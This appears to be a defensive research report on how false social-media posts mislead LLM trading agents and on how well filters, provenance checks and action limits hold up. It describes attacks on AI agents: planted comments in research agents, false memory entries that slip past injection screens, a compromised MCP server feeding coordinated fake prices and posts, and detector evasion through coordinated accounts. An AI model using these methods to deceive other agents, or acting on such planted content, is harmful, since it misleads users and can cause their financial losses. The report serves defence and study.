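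Popularity counts can also pass an error from one agent to later ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose items from a catalogue one after another, and each recommendation raised a count that later agents could see. The researchers ran several copies of this setup and compared the results with those of agents that chose independently. They concluded that such systems are vulnerable to runaway cascades.

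Someone can profit by starting such a cascade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulated trader that controlled a language model's posts on a social feed. The trader learned to manipulate another trader that followed public opinion and raised its own profit by about 50%.

A chatbot's error could start the same kind of loop if a user posts the wrong answer, a search engine indexes the post, and another chatbot cites it. Earlier experiments show that chatbots make mistakes about breaking news and that research agents repeat comments from Reddit, but they don't show how often one error passes through the whole chain.

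### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026 and made such loops possible on a large scale. One agent's post there can become part of another agent's input. Meta acquired Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

Moltbook had far fewer independent participants than accounts. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, reports that 17,000 people owned about 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of 88 each. Weak identity checks also made it hard to tell an agent from a person. The security firm Wiz found that the site had exposed the login tokens of about 1.5 million accounts, so an intruder could have hijacked many of them and posted the same claim under many names.

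A popular post could probably have reached many agents quickly. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites research that found nearly all active agents were connected within a day. But agents returned one another's interactions far less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky, which suggests they mostly broadcast. The top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes, according to a study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), so most posts had little chance of starting a cascade.

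Agents influenced one another's behaviour. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. But an agent may copy a popular style of post without believing what it says, and these findings don't show how often agents accepted a false claim or acted on it elsewhere.

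### Corrections and opposing traders

In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, the price recovered without any denial of the rumour, because value traders bought. Doubling the number of value traders prevented a crash with 200 agents but not with 400. Real traders may also hesitate to bet against a rumour because, unlike the simulated ones, they don't know the asset's true value.

When a stock's price falls, some agents counter the fall by buying and others deepen it by selling. Without any headline, Gemini agents often bought more shares after a drop if they had only just bought the stock. DeepSeek agents tended to sell after a large fall if they were already losing money. When another seller caused a crash of 9.2%, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3%, while Luna agents had no effect. A false post can therefore cause agents that never read it to sell, because they react to the falling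 price.

A correction has to arrive early to prevent the first sales. In the simulation, the first orders arrived four minutes after the headline, and the rest followed within about four minutes. AP staff disclosed the 2013 hijacking within ten minutes, which was fast for people but would have been too late for most of these agents.

Agents must also read the correction and give it enough weight. Earlier tests are fairly encouraging about the weight they give it. Newer models were better at accepting corrections, and most chatbots stopped repeating one false story after Full Fact debunked it. But the ranking step may drop a plain denial before a trading agent sees it.

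Fact-checking had mixed results in the *MOSAIC* network. Liu and colleagues combined notes written by the agents with a separate model that could remove posts it judged false. With GPT-4o, false articles received 7 of 309 shares under this system, about the same proportion as the 2 of 86 without it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, false articles went from 2 of 57 shares to 0 of 284. When GPT-4o checked posts alone, without web search, only 22% of those it identified as false were false. These tests measured sharing, so they don't show whether an agent would reverse a trade.

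Buying the shares back wouldn't necessarily recover the loss. If thousands of agents read the regulator's denial and bought Norvale shares again, their combined orders would push up the price, and those that had sold near the bottom would have to pay more than they had sold for.

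## Can a filter recognise a false post from its text?

A filter can catch false posts that have an odd style or contradict facts it can look up, but it usually can't tell that a plausible report of a new event is false. In one 2026 study, a screening system that caught 83% of planted instructions let through all 360 plain false statements. Detectors that also use replies and links between accounts do better, but mostly after a post has spread. Because false posts are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it flags a post.

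### Why true and false reports can look the same

Suppose two accounts, on different days, post the same sentence saying that inspectors have entered Norvale's head office, and only one of the posts is true. A filter that reads only the sentence must treat both alike, so it either blocks the true post or passes the false one.

In arguing against text-only filters, Wang and Saxena describe a filter as a function *D*(*x*) that takes the text *x* and returns 1 to flag it or 0 to pass it. If a post says that inspectors came, whether they really did depends on events outside *x*. To the extent that true and false reports look alike to the filter, it can't catch more false ones without blocking more true ones.

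Some false posts do contain a giveaway. If a share *g* of them has a feature that no true post has, and the rest read exactly like true posts, the best possible result is:

share of false posts caught = *g* + (1 − *g*) × false-positive rate

If 30% of false posts have a giveaway in their text and a filter blocks 5% of genuine posts, the filter can catch at most 33.5% of false posts. To catch 80%, it would have to block about 71% of genuine posts. If no false posts had a giveaway, the filter would do no better than blocking posts at random.

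The argument applies only to a filter that evaluates one post at a time, uses only the text and acts before anyone has confirmed or denied the claim. A system that compares the post with market data, looks for other reports or checks who published it has more information.

In Wang and Saxena's wording experiment, a false arrest report stopped misleading the agent once it lost its named authority or its signs of urgency. Real breaking news has these features too, so a filter that blocked posts with them would also hide real events from the agent. This argument rests on the wording experiment, as Wang and Saxena did not test a filter on matched true and false reports. How much it matters in practice depends on *g*, the share of false posts that can be recognised from their text.

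### Posts that give themselves away

In 2013, an analyst noticed that the false Associated Press post didn't follow the agency's usual wording. False posts may also have a recognisable style, because people who invent news for money or political gain often use inflammatory language and clickbait headlines, according to *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017).

Writing style is a poor guide to whether a story is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a 2018 study that used style to detect highly partisan articles and fake news. The study measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of target articles found with the share of flagged articles that were flagged correctly. The method separated highly partisan articles from mainstream ones fairly well, with an F1 of 0.78, but its F1 for fake news was only 0.46.

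The signs of a false post also vary between collections of news. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) compares 16 collections. In one, 48% of the false items and 11% of the real ones had a negative tone. In another, the figures were 25% and 43%. A filter trained on the first collection to flag negative posts would make more mistakes on the second.

Researchers often score a detector on articles set aside from the collection it learned from. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news collection, points out that this score predicts performance elsewhere only if the news there is similar. The detector may have learned a quirk of the collection that other news doesn't share. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) found that in Twitter15 and Twitter16, two standard collections, information about when items appeared predicted their labels unrealistically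 well.

Text written to pass as evidence is harder to spot. *ADMIT* (2025) tested planted passages that invented official statements, cited nonexistent sources or imitated news reports. A fake-news classifier flagged only 53 of 2,000 planted passages and 2 of 2,000 genuine ones. The best of several tools for finding unusual text was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A contradiction with known facts is often a better clue than style. GPT-4o ignored fake market indicators that conflicted with the real ones in the same request, but GPT-5 often acted on them. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) reports that a Llama model relying on its own knowledge recognised 53% of 5,000 false headlines and 69% of 2,000 true ones. When the model could retrieve outside information, those figures rose to 99.8% and 85%.

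Even with retrieval, the model rejected about one true headline in seven. Retrieval also helps only if someone has already published the relevant facts, which may not have happened for this morning's rumour at Norvale. *CANDY* (2025) tested 16 language models and three reasoning models on Chinese misinformation and found that they struggled to fact-check time-sensitive events.

### Why instruction filters miss false claims

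Filters for prompt injection look for text meant to direct the model. The better ones also check whether an instruction fits its context. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a small language model trained to read the user's question together with the retrieved text. An instruction to delete earlier output, for example, is normal in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news story.

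On test data similar to its training data, Rai's detector caught 99.4% of malicious texts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless ones. Prompt-Guard-86M, a small detector from Meta, caught 90% but wrongly flagged 69%. But Rai's detector caught almost none of the passages in PoisonedRAG, a collection of fluent false facts, because it had learned to find instructions that didn't belong and these passages contained none.

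*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) found the same weakness in a system that screens what an agent stores in its long-term memory. The system caught 83.2% of planted instructions and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. Karunanidhi then added 360 false statements in ordinary language, such as that the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The system blocked none of them, and the agent's accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%, although the false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory.

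The filter could have recognised the playlist error only if it already had the right number. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about facts changed in place, such as one name swapped for another. Its detector scored an F1 of 0.968 on planted instructions but missed nearly all of these edits, and adjusting its thresholds didn't help.

Instruction filters are still useful for agents that can send email or run files, but a high score on a prompt-injection test gives a broker almost no information about how an agent will handle a false report of an arrest.

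### The Cornell Tech defence tests

Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell Tech researchers who got an invented product into research reports with one planted line, also tested several defences. The first used perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* words or word pieces *w*₁ to *w*ₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ *n*) × Σ ln P(*w*ᵢ | all earlier words))

Text has low perplexity when a model can easily predict each word. Some older attacks used software to search for strings of words that would mislead a model. These strings often looked like gibberish, so a filter could catch them by blocking text with unusually high perplexity.

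The researchers compared 300 search snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of similar length. They used GPT-2, an older language model, and measured success with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, scored 0.675, and two related measures scored 0.650 and 0.615.

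Even these weak scores depend on treating fluent text as suspicious. A language model had written the planted text, which was more predictable than the ordinary comments. A standard filter blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text that is hard to predict, so it would have removed more genuine comments than planted ones. Reversing the filter to block predictable text would penalise anyone who writes clearly.

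The researchers also checked whether a successful attack made the finished report look unusual. They scored how similar each altered report was to a clean report on the same question, with identical reports scoring 1. The average was between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the agent. Pairs of clean reports on different questions about the same subject averaged 0.72 to 0.80, so the altered reports didn't stand out.

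This comparison may make detection look harder than it is, because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. A fairer test would compare the altered reports with repeated clean reports on the same question. A defender also wouldn't normally have a clean report to compare against. Still, one added restaurant changes so little of a long report that overall similarity is unlikely to reveal it.

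The third defence removed eight sites with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's search results. This stopped the attack, because an agent can't repeat a comment planted in a Reddit thread it never sees. Blocking them also reduced the average number of pages retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2, because Co-STORM didn't search for replacements.

A language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. Their average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score captures what the reports lost. They think it mainly reflects how well the agent's underlying model writes and combines information. A report could replace first-hand advice on cancelling a subscription with equally fluent general advice and still get the same grade.

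Their doubts are reasonable, but they don't show that the loss was large. The paper's abstract says that blocking these sites degrades the reports, but the measured evidence is slight. Asking people whether the reports answered their questions would be a better test. Blocking also misses public forums that aren't on the list, and it would defeat the purpose of an agent that watches social media for early news.

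A language model could instead check each retrieved snippet. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the agents' model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. They didn't measure how many planted comments such a check would catch.

### Detectors that study replies

Many rumour detectors use people's reactions as well as the original post. They represent a conversation as a tree, with the post at the root and each reply connected to the message it answers. A neural network turns each message into a list of numbers, combines that list with those of neighbouring messages, and then classifies the whole conversation. *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model* (2025) explains that replies to rumours tend to express stronger opinions and emotions than replies to other claims.

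In *RumorGuard*, Xia and Jia (2026) add a step that gives more weight to informative replies. Their detector was right 87% to 96% of the time on five standard collections. Two of these, Twitter15 and Twitter16, have timing quirks that can make detectors look better than they are. Some of the collections have a separate label for rumours that turned out to be true, so a detected rumour isn't always false.

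All the detectors Xia and Jia compared had relatively low accuracy when only the original post was available. Their accuracy improved as replies arrived, but a trading agent may have placed its order by then.

In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and ChatGPT to identify rumours from the first post alone. On four collections, the models' F1 scores, averaged across rumours and non-rumours, ranged from 0.38 to 0.60. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two were equally common.

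Zeng and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on older events could recognise rumours about COVID-19. Their own method determines when enough posts have arrived, then uses a language model to reach a verdict.

| Detector | Trained on COVID-19 posts | Trained on PHEME (older events) | Trained on TWITTER (older events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERD | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| CED | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
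| HEARD | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| New method with ChatGPT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Every detector did worse on the unfamiliar event. All of them learned from only 50 labelled examples. More might raise the scores, but labelled examples are scarce when a new event begins.

Results can also differ sharply between events. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) reports that language models with basic prompts caught 42% of rumours about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, and wrongly flagged 10% of other posts. For the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris, they caught 16% of rumours and wrongly flagged 17% of other posts, so a flagged post was no more likely to be a rumour than an unflagged one.

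Someone who controls enough accounts can also mislead a detector that relies on sharing patterns. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Haoran Wang, 2023) describes a simulation in which such accounts changed which stories they shared. Against the weakest detector, this disguised fake news in up to 92% of attempts. Accounts with a record of sharing real news had the most influence, which would make hijacked accounts especially useful to an attacker. Widely shared stories were harder to disguise because each extra account made less difference.

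### Bots and coordinated accounts

Bot detectors assess the account instead of the claim, using its profile, posting habits and writing. Language models have made bots harder to detect by making their text more varied and natural. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites an earlier simulation, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data were less accurate on bots that used language models. Detectors such as *TRACE-Bot* (2026) combine text with behaviour to find these newer bots.

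Language models asked to identify bots have had modest success. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.67 for Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on three standard datasets. Training on newer bots can help a conventional detector. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025), a detector trained on posts from bots that kept adapting did better on unfamiliar communities.

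A bot check doesn't establish whether a post is true, since a bot can relay a genuine earthquake warning and a person can invent an investigation at Norvale. A hijacked account may also pass the check, because most of its history comes from its real owner.

Coordination detectors look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. They assume that genuine users are at least somewhat individual in what they share and when, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026). *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes the usual method. Software measures how many links, reposts or replies each pair of accounts has in common, connects the most similar pairs and searches the resulting network for close-knit groups. One common measure is Jaccard similarity:

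similarity = items both accounts share ÷ items either account shares

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for pairs of Moltbook accounts that posted at similar times. It measured similarity as the number of ten-minute periods in which both accounts posted, divided by the number in which at least one did. For example, if one account posts in 12 periods and another in 10, and eight of those periods are shared, they cover 14 periods together and their similarity is 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the paper found 160 matching pairs. It also looked for duplicate posts, numbered variants of the same name and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one of these signs.

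These signs don't prove deception. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that some coordinated patterns arise without manipulation. Agents could produce more of these patterns, because thousands of unrelated owners may run the same model on the same feed, and their agents may publish similar posts within minutes.

A real campaign can hide by varying its wording and timing. Comparing the meaning of posts may still connect accounts that paraphrase or translate the same message, but *TeleTwin* leaves open the question of how well this works. Coordination detectors cannot help with a false claim that only one account has posted.

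### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 posts, of which 10 are false. Its detector catches 95% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. On average:

correct alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5

share of alarms that are right = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 499.5) = 1.9%

If half the posts were false, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection* (2025) points out that researchers have traditionally treated rumours and other posts as about equally common, which doesn't match real feeds.

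For half its alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,050 genuine posts. Even the cautious classifier in *ADMIT* might not meet that standard on a feed like this. At the rates measured in that paper, it would raise about ten false alarms per 10,000 posts and catch one false post in roughly every four such feeds, so only about 3% of its alarms would be right.

An alarm from the 95% detector is still useful, because it raises the probability that a post is false from 0.1% to 1.9%. An agent that deleted every flagged post would lose about 500 genuine posts to stop nine or ten false ones. If it looked for a second source instead, it would lose only time.

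## Can an agent check who really posted something?

An agent can often check which account published a post, and sometimes whether anyone has changed the content since, but it usually can't check who was using the account. In 2026 a Russian propaganda campaign posted from hundreds of real Bluesky accounts, and checking their usernames or digital signatures would have found nothing wrong. A matching statement on an organisation's website or in an official filing is stronger evidence, but genuine early reports usually have neither.

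### Four separate questions

Suppose an account in Norvale's name posts that the company's finance chief has resigned, and includes a photo of the resignation letter. An agent might ask whose account it is, whether the owner still controls it, whether anyone has altered the post or the photo, and whether the finance chief really resigned. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The account could be Norvale's, but a hijacker could have written the post. Even if Norvale controls the account, the company could have posted something false.

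The table shows what each check can establish when it works as intended.

| Check | Whose account is it? | Does the owner control it? | Is the content unaltered? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid blue badge on X | No | No | No | No |
| Gold or grey badge on X | Yes | No | No | No |
| Web domain as a Bluesky username | Yes, if it is the right domain | No | No | No |
| Signature on a Bluesky post | Only with a domain or badge | No | Yes | No |
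| Content Credentials on a photo or video | No | No | Yes, since signing | No |
| Same statement on the company's website or in a filing | Supports it | Supports it | Supports it | Shows only that the company says so |

### Badges on X

According to X, a blue checkmark means that an account subscribes to X Premium and meets the eligibility rules. X no longer reviews these accounts to confirm that they are "active, notable and authentic", although subscribers can separately verify their identity. A gold checkmark marks an organisation's official account. A grey one marks a government body, an international organisation or an official, and X's *About grey checkmark* also includes the spouses of heads of state. Accounts connected to an organisation can also have a small badge with its profile picture.

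An agent sees the badge that people see next to an account's name only if its software requests it. X's *Data Dictionary* describes the data that programs can read from the platform. By default, a post arrives with its ID number, text and a list of its edited versions. If the software also requests the author's details, it gets only an ID number, display name and username. It must also request the badge type, any affiliation or parody label, the result of an identity check and the date the account opened.

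The same documentation describes the "verified" field as a sign that an account of public interest is authentic, but this is outdated because people can now buy the badge. An agent that reads only this field might mistake a paying subscriber for a regulator. The separate field for badge type is safer to use because it distinguishes "blue" from "business" and "government".

The agent can also check the account's ID number. Usernames on X can change, and a spoofed account's username can differ from the real one by a single letter. If the agent has already saved the ID number of Norvale's real account, it can spot the imitation however similar the names look.

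### Web domains on Bluesky

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open set of rules for social networks. The protocol lets people use a web domain they control as their username, and more than 270,000 accounts had done so by April 2025, according to Bluesky (2025).

Every account has an identifier that stays the same when the username changes. To use its domain as a username, Norvale puts this identifier in the domain's records or in a file on its website, which an outsider normally can't do. An agent can look up the domain to find the identifier, then look up the identifier to find a public document that lists the account's username, the server that hosts it and a key for checking its signatures, as AT Protocol's *Identity* explains.

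The agent must confirm that this document names the same domain. Without this second step, anyone could point a domain at Norvale's account and create a false alias for it, according to AT Protocol's *Handle*. The specification also warns about domains that look like a well-known one, such as one with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. A successful check proves that the account holder controls the domain, but the agent still needs another source to learn which domain is Norvale's.

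Copies of popular accounts are common on Bluesky. Indicator's *44 of the top 100 Bluesky accounts have a duplicate* describes a manual search for copies of the 500 most-followed accounts. Of the 305 that represented a named person, at least 74 had been copied, and most copies reused the original's biography and picture.

In April 2025, Bluesky added badges for notable accounts that it considers authentic. It also lets selected organisations issue badges, so The New York Times, for example, can confirm which accounts belong to its journalists. Readers can see who issued each badge.

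### How a digital signature works

An account creates signatures with its private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Software first runs the data through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number called a hash. Changing even one comma produces a different hash.

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the data)

result = Check(public key, hash of the data, signature)

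The check succeeds only if the data is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key.

Bluesky's protocol doesn't sign each post separately. It arranges the hashes of all an account's public records in a tree, according to AT Protocol's *Repository*. In a simplified tree with two posts, the top hash would be:

top hash = hash(hash of post 1, hash of post 2)

Changing any post changes the hash at the top of the account's tree of records. The server signs this top hash together with the account's identifier and a version number. To check one post, an agent recalculates the hashes from that post to the top of the tree and checks the signature. Each branch splits about four ways, so an account with a million records has a tree of about ten levels, and the agent needs only a small part of it.

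An agent has to make this check early, because an account can delete a post without leaving a trace, and old signatures can become hard to verify once the account changes its key. An agent that may later need to show what it read should save the proof along with the post.

The larger weakness is that the server hosting the account normally holds the private key, according to AT Protocol's *Account recovery*, and signs on the user's behalf. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password therefore gets valid signatures too. Users can keep a separate recovery key, which helps them regain control but doesn't stop an intruder from posting in the meantime.

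Many agents probably never receive the signatures. AT Protocol's *Introducing Jetstream* (2024) describes a simpler stream of posts that leaves them out. Jetstream's developers warned that it was probably the wrong tool when it matters "who said what", and suspected that many users of the full stream were already skipping the signature check. Bluesky's current guidance recommends the full stream for checking signatures and Jetstream for nearly everything else. An agent that uses someone else's Jetstream server has to trust the server's operator to report each post's author and text correctly.

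### Content Credentials for images and video

Content Credentials are a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for recording where a photo, video or other file came from. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator attaches a signed record with statements about how it made or changed the file. The record also contains a hash that ties it to that file. The signatures use X.509 certificates, the kind websites use for secure connections (C2PA, 2025).

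To check a file, software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted signers. A trusted time-stamp can show that the signer's certificate was valid when the file was signed. C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases trust on the signer's identity, so a valid record is only as reliable as the signer.

The C2PA glossary defines authenticity in terms of facts that software can verify "as not having been tampered with", which is narrower than truth. A genuine photo of an old factory fire, with valid credentials, could still appear under a false post about a fire at Norvale today. The credentials might include the photo's date, but that would help only if the agent compared it with the post.

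Content Credentials can also expose a fabrication. OpenAI's video generator Sora used them to label its videos as made with generative AI. But when The Washington Post posted a Sora video to eight platforms, none kept the credentials or let users see them, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube gave any indication of the video's origin. Platforms usually create a new file from each upload, as Magnet Forensics' *Getting to the source* explains, so the original data can disappear even if nobody meant to remove it.

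Support for C2PA was still patchy in March 2026. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a study in which Pinterest recognised C2PA data from OpenAI but not from Google. YouTube uses C2PA to label videos as "captured with a camera", but only if the creator used suitable equipment or software. Most genuine images will therefore reach an agent without credentials, so missing credentials are not a sign of forgery.

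A screenshot is a new image, so it doesn't carry the original photo's credentials or the original post's signature. Anyone can also make a screenshot of a post that never existed. A repost is more useful because it can lead back to the source. On X, an agent can request the ID of the original post and then fetch it. C2PA also supports watermarks and image fingerprints, which can survive some changes to a file and help software find the original record. The agent loses all of this if its software converts the picture to a caption before the model sees it.

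### Do agents use this information?

Published designs for trading agents seldom make full use of information about where news and posts come from. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified a news item's source and compared the item with other outlets' coverage. The year of posts that Sua and colleagues collected has no author field, so an agent trained or tested on it could not use badges.

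When models do receive a source's name, they often take it into account, even if nothing authenticates it. But the experiments behind this finding included the name in the text, so they don't show how a model would treat a real badge or a verified signature.

Ordinary software should check the badge, domain or signature and pass the result to the model in a separate field. If the model has to judge from the text whether an account is genuine, a spoofed account could write "official account" in its display name and gain the same trust as a real one.

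### Hijacked accounts

Starting in April 2026, intruders posted fake news reports from hundreds of real Bluesky accounts whose owners included journalists, professors and filmmakers. Researchers at Clemson University linked the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a company in Moscow. Bluesky said its own systems were intact and the intruders had probably used leaked login details, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026). The posts averaged 50 views before Bluesky removed them.

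Many of the posts were out of character. Ben Gilbert, a professor in Colorado, rarely posts and mostly writes about natural resources, but Gilbert's account published a video that blamed France's support for Ukraine for a police shortage. Pamela Wood, a political reporter in Baltimore, mainly shares her own articles and had not posted for several days when a video about Ukraine appeared on her account. Both cases come from The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026).

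An agent could look for similar signs, such as a sudden change of subject, language or format after a long silence. It shouldn't treat an account's age as proof of reliability, since most of the hijacked accounts were old and dormant. The platform has better evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a recent change of phone number, but X's documented user fields don't give outside agents this information.

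These signs work less well for the accounts that matter most to a trading agent. AP regularly reports explosions, and the false post in 2013 differed from its usual style only in small details, which an intruder could now get right with a language model's help. Important true news can also be out of character. If Norvale's account normally advertises pumps, a real safety recall would look as odd as a hijacker's post. Unusual content is therefore a reason to check a post further, but not enough reason to dismiss it.

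The owner may not notice for some time. Gilbert learned of the video when The New York Times got in touch, and Wood was on holiday when Bluesky suspended her account. An agent can't assume a post is genuine just because the owner hasn't denied it.

Accounts on networks for agents can be hijacked too. According to Tran, anyone with one of the login tokens Moltbook exposed could edit or delete an agent's existing posts and write new ones. A post that was genuine when one agent read it could have been changed by the time another did.

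### A second channel

An intruder who controls an organisation's social media account may not control its website, press releases or other accounts, as in the AP and SEC hijackings.

How much a second channel helps depends on how separate it is:

P(both hijacked) = P(account hijacked) × P(website hijacked | account hijacked)

To use invented numbers, suppose the chance that someone hijacks the account on a given day is 1 in 50,000, and the same is true of the website. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 2.5 billion. But the same employee might manage both with similar passwords. If one in ten intruders who take over the account can also change the website, the chance of both is 1 in 500,000. Checking both is still ten times safer than relying on the account alone, but a double hijacking is 5,000 times more likely than it would be if the two were independent.

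Some second channels only copy the first. If Norvale's home page automatically displays the company's latest posts, a false post will appear there too. The agent should instead look for a separate press release, using a web address it has already saved, because a link in the post could lead to a fake copy of the site.

### Claims tied to an official record

Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims that the company concerned has officially confirmed, for example in a filing on EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company documents. They haven't tested the idea and say the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist yet. A signed post wouldn't qualify, because a signature shows where a claim came from but not whether it is true.

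The agent would look up Norvale in EDGAR, find a filing from the right date and check whether it reports the resignation. It couldn't rely on a filing number in the post, since a false post can cite a real filing about something else. It would also need to check who submitted the document, because EDGAR includes filings that other people make about a company. Even a genuine filing can contain a false statement, although a company that lies in one takes a serious legal risk.

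For some claims, an agent loses little by waiting for an official record. The SEC can't approve a fund without making a decision, so an agent could look for that decision before buying bitcoin. Other events happen well before anyone files a document. US rules have generally given companies four business days to report the departure of a finance chief, and Norvale's employee could see inspectors arrive long before any official notice.

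Wang and Saxena acknowledge that genuine early rumours also lack official confirmation. If only 5 of 100 true first reports already had an official record, an agent that ignored the rest would wrongly reject 95 of them, a false-positive rate of 95%. Requiring an official record would protect the agent from most fabricated posts, but it would remove nearly all the benefit of reading social media early.

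### When the tool is compromised

An agent may check the right account and still read a false post, because the software that connects it to the platform can change the data. Yan and colleagues tested this in *TradeTrap* with a compromised MCP server, the program that gave their trading agent access to prices and to posts from X and Reddit. The server worked normally until a chosen date. It then returned false prices and false posts, which were designed to support each other and which the agent had no way to verify.

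On October 22, 2025, in the simulation, the server reported that Microsoft shares had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple shares 60% to $100. The agent treated this as a bargain and bought five Microsoft and nine Apple shares for $1,900. The next day, the server reported prices of about $521 and $258. The agent sold everything to secure its apparent gain of about $3,029, noting speculation on X and Reddit that the recovery wouldn't last. On the third day, it wrongly treated the nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and made no trade.

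The reported falls imply that the shares had been worth about $513 and $250. At those prices, the agent's 14 shares would have cost roughly $4,800, but it had only $2,639. A price quote from a separate source, such as the broker, would have exposed the false crash before the agent bought any shares.

Yan and colleagues describe one sequence of trades, don't give a success rate for this attack, and didn't test the false prices and false posts separately. The agent's notes list the price changes as the main reason for its trades, so the posts may have made little difference. Still, the test shows that two matching signals can come from one compromised source.

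An agent could avoid this problem by getting prices and posts through separate connections. For Bluesky posts, it could also request the signed records and check the signatures itself. A compromised server couldn't forge a signature without the account's key, though it could still withhold a genuine post, such as Norvale's denial. X's documentation lists no signature field for posts, so an agent that reads X through someone else's tool has to trust the tool or fetch the post again another way.

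## How can an agent's actions be limited when a post is unconfirmed?

An agent's software can limit how the agent acts on an unconfirmed post without knowing whether the post is true. It can cap the size of a trade, wait for a second source or ask the owner for approval. Each of these limits costs money when the post turns out to be true, and there is little evidence yet on how well they work. Wang and Saxena propose scaling each trade to a trust score but have published no results for this. US, UK and EU rules already make firms check automated orders, but an order of normal size and price would pass those checks even if false news had caused it.

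### Limiting the action instead of judging the claim

A filter either shows the agent the Norvale rumour or hides it. An action gate is a rule outside the model that limits what an agent may do on weak evidence. With a gate, the agent still reads the post and may believe it, but ordinary software then shrinks, delays or rejects the order.

Even if a false post misleads the model, it can't change a limit set in separate code. Wang and Saxena's GPT-4o-mini trader already receives a maximum number of shares with each request. Such code could lower that maximum while a claim is unconfirmed, then check the finished order in case the model ignored the limit.

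An order doesn't show which piece of news caused it, so the software could run the agent twice, with and without the unconfirmed post, much as Wang and Saxena do when they measure attacks. If the agent would hold without the post and buy $16,000 of Norvale shares with it, the post accounts for the whole purchase. If it would buy $10,000 without the post and nothing with it, the post caused a $10,000 change. A gate that allowed a change of only $2,000 would let the agent cut its purchase to $8,000 but not cancel it.

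### Six kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a cap on how much one item can change a position. Wang and Saxena suggest that no single claim without official confirmation should move more than a set fraction of the portfolio. Most of their successful attacks made the agent switch between buying, selling and holding, so a cap would not prevent many of the wrong decisions, but it would reduce the losses from them. The cap should apply to all posts about the same claim combined. If each post could trigger $2,000 of purchases, ten accounts repeating one rumour could trigger $20,000.

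An agent can also require stronger evidence when more is at stake. For example, it might trade up to 5% of its buying power on one post and up to 25% after a second report from a source that didn't copy the first. Any larger trade would require an official record, such as a company filing. A forger could still trigger a small trade easily, but would need much better evidence to trigger a large one.

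Another option, proposed by Wang and Saxena, is for the agent to attach a level of uncertainty to each claim and take a smaller position when a dramatic claim comes from a weak source. Their test agent's output had no field for uncertainty, so this would require a new format. The uncertainty level shouldn't come only from the model's own confidence, since GPT-4o was 90% confident in a planted figure in Shah and Ozgur's test.

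Waiting for independent confirmation prevents the first mistaken trade, but the news may lose its trading value in the meantime. The agent also needs a time limit and a default action for when it expires, because some true reports are never confirmed. If thousands of agents wait for the same announcement, they may all trade at once when it arrives.

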